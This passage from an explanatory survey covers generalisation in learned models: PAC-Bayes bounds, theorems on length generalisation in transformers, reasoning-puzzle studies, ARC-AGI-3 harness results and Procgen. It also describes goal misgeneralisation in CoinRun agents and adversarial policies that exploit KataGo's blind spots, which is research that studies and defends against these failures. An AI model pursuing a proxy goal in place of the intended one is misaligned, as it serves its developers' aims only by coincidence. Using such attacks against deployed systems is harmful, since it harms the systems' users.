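Treating an entire episode as one example restores the independence that the bounds need. Suppose a developer trains a robot in rooms drawn at random from some distribution and will later use it in rooms from the same distribution. Each policy has a fixed loss in each room, such as its probability of hitting the furniture. The PAC-Bayes formula applies with rooms as the examples and a distribution over policies as $Q$. The robot's influence on its own observations does not violate independence, because it occurs within a single example.

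The drawback is that $m$ now counts environments, so a robot that takes a million steps in ten rooms has only ten examples. With a divergence of 20 (an invented figure), the penalty at 95% confidence is about 12 percentage points for 1,000 rooms and just under 4 for 10,000. The bound also applies to an average over rooms, so a policy with a low bound may still fail every time in a particular room.

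If the agent instead learns from one long stream of experience, the bound has to account for the dependence between steps. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the basic PAC-Bayes inequality assumes bounded losses and independent data, and that typical reinforcement learning violates both assumptions. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that includes the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the agent's situation depends very little on where it started. When the mixing time is long, a million steps carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. The paper reports non-vacuous certificates for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning method, on several continuous control tasks.

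Zhu and colleagues use the episode approach for their database task, in which the model may query a database for up to five turns before it answers. The database always gives the same reply to the same query, so the exchange depends only on the question, the model and the random numbers used to pick the model's words. Their theorem also covers random environments whose distribution stays fixed. They exclude live web tools and other environments that may change between training and use.

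## When training on short inputs guarantees correctness on long ones

Suppose a developer trains a network to add numbers of up to 20 digits and wants it to add numbers of 2,000 digits. Statistical bounds computed from the training examples don't cover the longer numbers, so some other assumption has to link short inputs to long ones. Theorists usually assume that the right rule belongs to a known family of fairly simple rules. They can then work out the input length up to which a learner must see correct answers to rule out every other rule in the family.

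### Telling rules apart

Most of this theory concerns yes-or-no tasks on strings of letters, where a rule accepts some strings and rejects the rest. In the majority task, the learner decides whether a string contains more a's than b's, and in the parity task, whether the number of a's is even. The learner sees the right answer for every string up to some length $N$.

E. Mark Gold described a general method in 1967. The learner lists the candidate rules from simplest to most complex and always returns the first one that agrees with all the examples so far. Only finitely many wrong rules come before the right one, and each gives a wrong answer on some string. Once the training length $N$ is large enough to include those strings, the learner returns the right rule and keeps returning it. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) points out that this "identification in the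 limit" works for a very wide range of rules, including many that transformers fail to learn in practice. However, it gives no way to tell whether $N$ is large enough, and the required length could be impractically large.

Chen and colleagues therefore look for a bound on $N$ that depends on how complex the right rule is. Consider all rules with a description of size at most $c$. For each pair of rules $P$ and $Q$ that differ at all, find the shortest string on which they disagree. The length complexity is the greatest length among these strings:

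$$f(c) = \max_{P \ne Q} \; \min\{\, |w| : P(w) \ne Q(w) \,\}.$$

Suppose a learner considers only rules of size at most $c$, and the right rule is one of them. If it trains on every string up to length $f(c)$, only the right rule fits the data. With any shorter limit, at least two rules could still fit, and no learning method could guarantee picking the right one.

Finite automata are an easy case. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, is always in one of a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. Parity takes two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". According to Chen and colleagues, if two automata with at most $c$ states each accept different sets of strings, they disagree on some string of length at most $2c-2$, which is 18 for $c = 10$.

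The proof pools the states of both automata, at most 20 in all, and starts with two groups, the accepting and the non-accepting states. The first step separates any two states in a group that lead to different answers after one more letter, the second step does the same for two more letters, and so on. If one step splits no group, no later step will. Each step that splits a group adds at least one, and 20 states form at most 20 groups, so the splitting ends within 18 steps. If the two starting states are still in the same group, the automata agree on every string.

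If an automaton with at most 10 states can compute a rule for accepting or rejecting strings of a's and b's, the correct labels for the 524,287 strings of at most 18 letters determine the rule for strings of every length. This guarantee depends on the limit on the number of states. For example, an automaton with 1,001 states can accept strings with fewer than 1,000 a's and reject all others. It agrees with the rule "accept everything" on all strings of up to 999 letters.

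### Programming languages that describe transformers

Unlike an automaton, a transformer passes the whole string through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, a step called attention, and then processes the result independently of the other positions. Because the number of layers doesn't grow with the string, a single pass can't run a loop with one round per letter, as column addition does with digits.

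In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the steps inside a transformer. Hattie Zhou and colleagues then created RASP-L, a version that restricts how a program can use position numbers. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), they conjectured that transformers are likely to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP-L program solves. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying strings without repeated symbols among the tasks that fit the conjecture. Transformers generalise poorly on addition, parity and copying strings with repeats, which have no known RASP-L program. The way a task is presented also matters. Zhou and colleagues used their conjecture to improve the training set-up, and obtained what they call the first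 strong length generalisation on parity and addition by transformers trained from scratch.

RASP-L had no complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP ("counting RASP"), which is fully defined, in 2024. A C-RASP program is a list of lines, each of which computes a value at every position in the string. A line can test which letter is at a position, count the positions so far where a condition holds, add or subtract counts, compare them, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The program accepts the string if its last line is true at the last position. If $\#a$ is the number of a's so far, and $\#b$ the number of b's, the majority program is $\#a > \#b$.

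Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for matching brackets that nest at most four deep. With a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, it amounts to this:

| Line | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\#a - \#b \ge 0$ | No bracket has closed before it opened |
| 2 | $\#a - \#b \le 4$ | At most four brackets are open |
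| 3 | The number of positions so far where line 1 or 2 fails is 0 | The limits have held throughout |
| 4 | Line 3 holds and $\#a = \#b$ | Every bracket has closed |

The string abba has equal numbers of a's and b's, but after its third letter $\#a - \#b$ is −1, so line 3 fails and the program rejects the string. Line 3 counts the positions where a condition fails, and that condition also depends on counts. A program with one count inside another has depth two, while the majority program has depth one.

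Parity has no C-RASP program. Roughly speaking, comparisons can detect whether a count has passed a threshold, but the answer to parity flips with every additional *a*.

### A guarantee in the limit

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner considers the transformers that are correct on every input of up to $n/2$ letters and picks one with nearly the smallest complexity penalty. The penalty increases with the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the weights, among other things. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every $n$ above some length $N_0$, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ letters.

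The proof resembles Gold's argument. The penalty leaves the learner only finitely many algorithms to choose from, although many different sets of weights can implement each one. Every wrong algorithm makes an error at some length, and once the training data include those lengths, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem also covers programs that use simple facts about position, such as whether a position is odd or even, or which letter came just before.

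Column addition falls outside the theorem. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the transformers their theorem covers, the computation in the second half of the input can use only an amount of information proportional to $\log n$ from the first half. If the first number fills the first half and the second number fills the second, this is too little for addition. The sum and the second number together determine the first number, and an arbitrary number of $n$ digits takes about $3.3n$ bits to describe, so for long enough numbers the network lacks the information to write the sum.

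Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They used 17 simple languages (sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise), found C-RASP programs for 13 of them and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern with training strings of up to 200 letters and test strings of up to 500. The existence of a C-RASP program is therefore a good predictor of whether transformers will generalise on a task at moderate lengths.

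It is less clear why ordinary training should behave like the idealised learner. The learner's penalty includes a term that discourages attention between distant positions. Standard training has no such term, but Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights keep its value small. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), however, predicts that a large transformer with random starting weights will mix many computations chaotically, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists. The experiments support Huang and colleagues' view for these small tasks, but their theorem doesn't give a value for $N_0$.

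### When someone can calculate the length

Chen and colleagues show that computing a sufficient training length is equivalent to deciding whether two rules agree on every string. Given a method for deciding this, one can discard all pairs of rules up to size $c$ that agree everywhere, then test the remaining pairs on longer and longer strings until each pair disagrees. The length at which the last pair disagrees gives the length complexity. Conversely, given a method for computing a sufficient length, one can decide whether two rules agree by testing them on all strings up to that length.

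Context-free grammars, which programmers use to define the syntax of programming languages, have one kind of guarantee but not the other. Gold's learner identifies them in the limit, but no computable training length exists for them, because no general method can decide whether two such grammars describe the same strings.

Chen and colleagues obtained partial results for C-RASP. If the constants in a program are at most $T$, training on strings of length proportional to $T^2$ guarantees correctness on longer ones for a class of depth-one programs that includes majority. For a restricted class of depth-two programs with $K$ inner counts, the sufficient length is $T^{O(K)}$.

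Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, worked with transformers directly. Given two networks and a long string, they construct a short string on which each network gives nearly the same output as on the long one. If the networks agree on all short strings, they must then nearly agree on the long string as well. In a one-layer network, the output depends mainly on the proportions of the letters that receive attention, and a short string can reproduce those proportions approximately. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the sufficient length is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

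$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta^7\,\tau^2\,|\Sigma|^6\,(L/\varepsilon)^2.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, $L$ a measure of the size of the weights and $|\Sigma|$ the number of letters in the alphabet. $\Delta$ and $\tau$ describe how the network uses positions. With 16 bits and a gap of 1, the term $2^{p/\gamma}$ is 65,536, and halving the gap raises it to about 4.3 billion. Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for two-layer networks with unlimited precision, which grows with the size of the weights.

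### No computable bound from depth two

Yang and colleagues proved that no such formula exists for C-RASP in general, even for programs of depth two. Their proof uses the tenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, which was to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists.

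The proof turns a polynomial equation into a C-RASP program. Any such equation can be broken into small ones of the forms $x = c$, $x + y = z$ and $x \cdot y = z$. Each variable has its own letter, and the number of times that letter occurs in a string represents the variable's value. For addition, the program only needs to compare counts, $\#x + \#y = \#z$.

Multiplication takes more work, because C-RASP can't multiply two counts. The string has to show the product as repeated addition. For 3 × 2 = 6, it is

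$$xxx \;\; zzz\,y\,ZZZ\,Y \;\; zzz\,y\,ZZZ\,Y,$$

where the spaces are only for readability and the capitals are extra letters that help with the checking. The program requires the letters to come in this order. It also requires that $\#z - \#Z$ equals $\#x$ at every y, and that $\#z$ equals $\#Z$ at every Y. Each block must then contain exactly as many z's as there are x's. There is one y per block, so the total number of z's is $\#x$ times $\#y$.

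A larger program for the whole equation reads the strings for all the small equations one after another, with separators between them, and checks that each variable has the same count wherever it appears. It accepts some string if and only if the original equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers.

This program differs from one that rejects everything only if the equation has a solution. If someone could compute a bound on the length complexity, they could run the program on every string up to that bound. Any accepted string would give a solution, and if the program accepted none, the equation would have no solution. Matiyasevich proved that no such general method exists. The training length that C-RASP programs need in the worst case therefore grows faster with program size than any computable function.

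Despite this result, a sufficient length always exists, because there are only finitely many programs of each size, and it may be short for a particular task. The result also doesn't contradict the earlier two-layer bounds. Chen and colleagues' restricted programs lack constants such as the 4 in the bracket program, and Yang and colleagues prove that these restricted programs can't recognise brackets with limited nesting. Izzo and colleagues assume that the processing at each position responds smoothly to its input, while all the translations from C-RASP to transformers that Yang and colleagues know of use an abrupt step such as rounding.

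### The effect of rounding

The impossibility result applies to transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. If the network also rounds its attention weights, there is a computable bound. An equal average over $n$ letters gives each a weight of $1/n$. With ten binary digits after the point, this weight rounds down to zero once $n$ exceeds 1,024. Such a network can count only up to a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues show that it can compute exactly what can be expressed in C-RASP₊, a fragment of C-RASP whose programs add counts but never subtract them.

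The length complexity of these fixed-precision transformers is exponential in their precision, width and number of layers. Yang and colleagues also show that this can't be improved in general. A one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least $2^p$ a's. Distinguishing it from a network that rejects every string requires an input of at least $2^p$ letters, which is over a billion for 30 bits.

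The fixed-precision transformers that this bound covers can't express majority. Real computers round everywhere, so on this theory no ordinary transformer computes majority at every length, although trained ones do well at the lengths that researchers have tested. This is again the mismatch between mathematical integers and Java's 32-bit integers, since a network can follow the right rule until its number format can no longer represent the values it needs.

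### How many strings, and how long

If the learner has to see every string up to a length bound, even a modest bound requires a huge number of examples. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ strings of a's and b's with up to 100 letters. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the learner needs only the strings with a short compressed description, such as "a million a's, then a b, then a million a's". If two C-RASP₊ programs differ, they disagree on some string whose compressed description is at most polynomially longer than the programs, and the same holds for two programs of depth one. The number of examples needed is therefore exponential in the size of the program, whereas the earlier bound was doubly exponential.

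Zetzsche and colleagues use this result to explain why trained transformers fail at parity even when strings may contain at most 50 a's. This limited parity has a C-RASP program, which lists the allowed counts 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50, so the guarantee in the limit applies. But the program's size grows in proportion to the highest allowed count, and they prove that it can't be shortened to a size proportional to that count's logarithm. Their bound on the number of examples therefore grows exponentially with the highest count. The counting task "more than 50 a's" needs only a single comparison, and its bound grows polynomially. In their experiments, transformers generalised almost perfectly on the counting task and failed on limited parity. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because an upper bound on the examples needed doesn't rule out success with fewer.

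In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026), Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn study a learner that sees only a random sample of strings. They model a fixed-precision transformer as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. A similar automaton can track whether two such transformers have disagreed so far. This second automaton changes state at most $C$ times, where $C$ depends on the size and precision of the networks, so two transformers that agree on every string of up to $C$ letters agree on all strings.

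In a random string over an alphabet of $s$ letters, each new letter has a probability of at least $1/s$ of moving this automaton to a new state, until it reaches one that it can't leave. Suppose the learner fits $N$ random strings of up to $K$ letters perfectly. Then with high probability, for random strings with any length limit of $K$ or more,

$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{\rho B}{N \cdot a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\big(\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ trials}\big),$$

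where each trial succeeds with probability $1/s$, $\rho$ is $s/(s-1)$, and $B$ depends on the size of the networks and the desired confidence.

Take $s = 2$ and an invented value of 20 for $C$. At $K = 20$, every trial has to succeed, so $a(K)$ is about one in a million. At $K = 40$, it is about 0.56, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed for the same bound by a factor of about 590,000. Beyond $K = 40$, $a(K)$ can't double, so adding strings helps more than lengthening them. Below $K = 20$, the formula gives no guarantee for any number of strings.

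Henry and colleagues tested this with ordinary gradient training. In one task, the network had to detect whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet, and the test strings were five times as long as the training strings. Using longer training strings often greatly reduced the number of strings needed, as the theory predicts. An older addition experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues describe, also suggests that longer training inputs help. Models with between 50 million and 3 billion weights, trained on 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones, but training on 30-digit numbers could lead to success on 60-digit ones.

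The new bound extends to longer strings, but it is still statistical and could miss a fault like the long carry in the adding network.

### From the idealised learner to gradient training

Apart from Henry and colleagues' sampling result, these guarantees assume that the learner sees every string up to the bound, or at least every compressible one. All of them assume that it fits its examples exactly or, for Izzo and colleagues, nearly so. They also limit the complexity of both the correct rule and the learned rule. Gold's learner meets this requirement by searching from the simplest rule upwards. A network trained by gradient descent could usually compute far more complicated rules, and these theorems don't prove that training will settle on a simple one. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, the guarantee in the limit concerns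 a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that converge to one algorithm. But a developer usually has a single network and a fixed training set.

Yang and colleagues argue that their negative results carry over to practice, since a task that is hard with perfect data and perfect fitting should be harder still for gradient training. The argument holds for a guarantee that must cover every rule in the family, because no learner can tell apart two rules that agree on all its examples. But a training method that happens to favour the rules people care about can succeed with much shorter strings than the worst case requires, and the results on majority suggest that this happens. Proofs about gradient training exist for some one-layer transformers and particular tasks, and Henry and colleagues expect that general multi-layer networks will need new methods.

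In principle, their agreement result could also certify a trained network without any assumption about training. Suppose a fixed-precision transformer provably computes the right rule. If the trained network gives the same outputs on every string of up to $C$ letters, the trained network is correct at every length. At ordinary precision, however, the constants in $C$ are so large that Henry and colleagues offer no realistic figure for any specific network. They leave open whether networks trained at much lower precision would have usable bounds.

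## What generalisation tests of models and agents have found

Theorems on length generalisation give no usable figure for a large trained network, so most of the evidence about how such networks generalise comes from tests on unfamiliar inputs. Some experimenters test a network on longer versions of a procedure it can already carry out. Others put agents into new environments or train opponents to find their mistakes.

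### Long runs of a known procedure

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of $n$ disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player can solve it by moving the top $n-1$ disks to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the other $n-1$ disks on top of it. If this procedure works for $n-1$ disks, it also works for $n$, so induction proves it correct for stacks of any height. It takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

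Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the puzzle to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate working before they answer. They used three other puzzles too: swapping two colours of checkers along a line, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. All four come in many sizes, and a simulator can check every move. They analysed 25 answers per model at each size. They allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens, and the models had to write out the moves themselves.

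Every model's accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and dropped to about zero beyond a size that differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but the models began to fail at about eight disks, which takes 255 moves. Near the size at which their accuracy reached about zero, the models also wrote less intermediate working, although most had plenty of tokens left.

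The researchers then put the solution procedure for two of the puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and the checkers, into the prompt. The models only had to follow it, but their accuracy didn't improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues find this surprising, because following a procedure should take much less computation than discovering one. They conclude that the models have trouble with exact computation and that their reasoning doesn't generalise beyond a certain complexity.

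Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days and blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution roughly 82,000, so no model with a 64,000-token limit could list the moves for 13 disks. This is correct, but it doesn't explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, since an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model said it would stop to keep the answer short. Stopping early would explain incomplete lists, but not illegal moves partway through.

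Lawsen also noticed that some of the river puzzles were impossible, because no solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people. The researchers had scored the models' answers to these puzzles as failures, so those results should be discarded. The general finding for that puzzle still holds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

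Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. The models did very well, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that they can state the procedure, but it doesn't test whether they can carry it out. It is also weaker evidence about reasoning, since textbooks and websites contain many programs for this puzzle. If the program is correct, the induction proof guarantees its solution for every number of disks and an ordinary computer can make the moves, but that guarantee doesn't extend to a model carrying out the procedure itself.

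### Small errors that build up

A collapse in accuracy can look like a sudden loss of ability even if its cause is gradual. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed that models fail on long repetitive tasks because small errors in attention build up until they change the output to a wrong token.

If each step had its own independent chance of failure, accuracy would fall as $(1-r)^c$ for a task of length $c$, but Raju and Netrapalli report that this formula fits their data poorly. They argue that the errors are not independent. The task uses only a few different tokens, such as the ten digits, and the network processes all of them with the same slightly inaccurate weights. The errors can therefore push in the same direction instead of cancelling out, and their typical size grows in proportion to $c$. The network picks a wrong token when the total error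 exceeds a threshold. If the error has $q$ independent components, each normally distributed, the accuracy is

$$a(c) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right),$$

where $r$ measures the noise per token, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is its incomplete version. For $q = 2$ this simplifies to $a(c) = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$.

As a hypothetical example, suppose $q = 2$ and $r$ is such that 99% of runs of length 100 are correct. The formula then gives 68% at length 200, 40% at length 300 and under 5% at length 1,000. If errors were independent, the same accuracy at length 100 would give 98%, 97% and 90% at those lengths.

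Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. To separate the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle, their version of the Tower of Hanoi always had ten disks, and they varied how many of the first moves the model had to list. They labelled the disks in random order to rule out memorised solutions, and told the model how to find which disk to move from the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counting from the right. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the formula fitted the curve.

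The fit makes accumulated error a plausible explanation, but it doesn't show how the errors arise. A formula with two adjustable numbers for each model and task can match many falling curves. Raju and Netrapalli also found that the data fit about as well if the typical error grows only with the square root of the length, although $q$ then takes larger values that are harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which a steady build-up of noise doesn't easily explain.

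The formula failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro did plain addition, and the model's errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to work digit by digit and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted again. If they are right, the induction that proves column addition correct can't be applied to the model's plain addition, because that induction relies on the same step being right in every column, and the model changes its method with the length of the numbers.

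In this account, better models have less noise, but any noise brings accuracy close to zero on long enough tasks. Since accuracy depends on $rc^2$, cutting $r$ by a factor of 100 only makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Changing the prompt can also help. For multiplication, Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that each digit was labelled with its place. With this prompt, Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary one.

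### Models with and without tools

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that avoids Lawsen's two main complaints. It generates new problems for 44 tasks, makes them small enough for the solution to fit within each model's output limit, and checks that a solution exists. Of the 101 models tested, most of the open-source ones solved the Tower of Hanoi well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. A six-disk solution has 63 moves and takes about 760 tokens at the benchmark's estimate of 12 per move, so the output limit can't explain the failure at six disks.

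Longer inputs didn't always make a task harder. In puzzles where letters stand for digits, one model's accuracy rose from 78% to 90% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues.

Tools made a large difference on the hardest tasks, which include Sudoku, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi:

| Model (2025) | No tools | Code execution | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
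| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.8% |

With all tools, the smallest of the three models did about as well as the largest. This suggests that much of the difference between them came from carrying out computations rather than choosing them. But even with tools, GPT-5 got more than a quarter of the problems wrong, so execution errors don't explain all the failures. Small differences in the table are weak evidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the hard-task score is 56.2% on the main leaderboard, but 42.1%, 56.4% and 61.2% in the comparison of tools.

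All of these results, like those on the Tower of Hanoi, come from models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the problem sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to where a frontier model of late 2026 would fail.

### New levels and misleading goals

Besides giving an agent longer inputs, a test can place it in a new environment, with a new layout or new rules. Until the late 2010s, researchers often trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, so a high score could reflect memorised routes. In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. Researchers train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on others. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on those they had trained on, and in some games closing this gap took as many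 as 10,000 training levels.

The held-out levels in Procgen come from the same generator as the training levels, so testing on them can miss an agent's reliance on anything those levels share. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) using CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs to the right past obstacles and collects a coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, trained agents often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

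This is called goal misgeneralisation: the agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the far right" had earned the same reward. The same problem arises in the theory of length generalisation, where no learner can tell apart two rules that agree on every example. Testing on more held-out levels of the usual kind would not have exposed the fault, because the coin is at the far right in all of them. Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure rarer, but to do that the researchers had to know which two goals the agent might confuse.

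### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released a much harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to find out what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with how many people needed in the same game. Humans can solve all the games, but at launch the best frontier model scored under 1%.

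ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, OpenAI's new model had scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The harness is the program that passes the state of the game to the model, sends the model's moves back, and controls how much of the past the model can see.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after its earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 scored 7.8% and 0.4%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness of the time. The harness deleted the model's private working after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. It also discarded the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the private working and summarised long histories instead of cutting them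 off, a method called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later ran the comparison itself on non-public games. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

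| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning switched off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain presumably came from how the harness handled the history.

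Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, as TNW notes, though many reports compare them directly. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The low scores in the spring and summer were therefore due partly to the models and partly to what the harness did not provide. A claim about how well a model generalises needs to specify the harness, just as a proof about a program needs to specify the machine's arithmetic.

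Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for navigation, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

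These results are strong evidence that learned systems can cope with unfamiliar rules, but they are not a guarantee of generalisation. ARC Prize cautions that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike the open-ended real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. Even a statistical bound would require the test games to be a random sample of the environments where the model is meant to be used.

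### Opponents that search for failures

Procgen and ARC-AGI-3 test an agent on situations prepared in advance, whereas an opponent can look for the situations the agent handles worst. Go is a good game for studying this. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The size of the search is measured in visits per move, and at 64 visits KataGo already plays better than any human.

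In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary network solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not access its weights, and KataGo did not learn during the attack. The first successful adversary played against KataGo without search and got it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this strategy, further training found a better one. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late.

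This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. The adversary is not a strong player, and human amateurs beat it. Human experts can also learn the attack and use it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

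KataGo's developer had already begun to repair the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that repair and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
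| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different network architecture | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

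From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The new networks defended well against the original adversary but still lost to rings of other shapes. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

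Fixed practice positions cover only attacks that have already been seen, so Tseng and colleagues next trained the two sides in turn. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds in most games. But a separate adversary, trained against the final KataGo with less than 5% of the total computing power used to train that version, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round adversary did better against deeper search, winning 42% even at 65,536 visits. To a human, the rings used in these attacks differ only slightly and are all easy to defend against. The network seems to have learned responses to particular rings without learning how to defend against rings in general.

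The remaining defence tested a theory about why cyclic attacks work. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of professional strength with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A cyclic attack still beat it in 78% of games. The original adversary, which had not been trained against the new program, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause. They suspect self-play training, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions.

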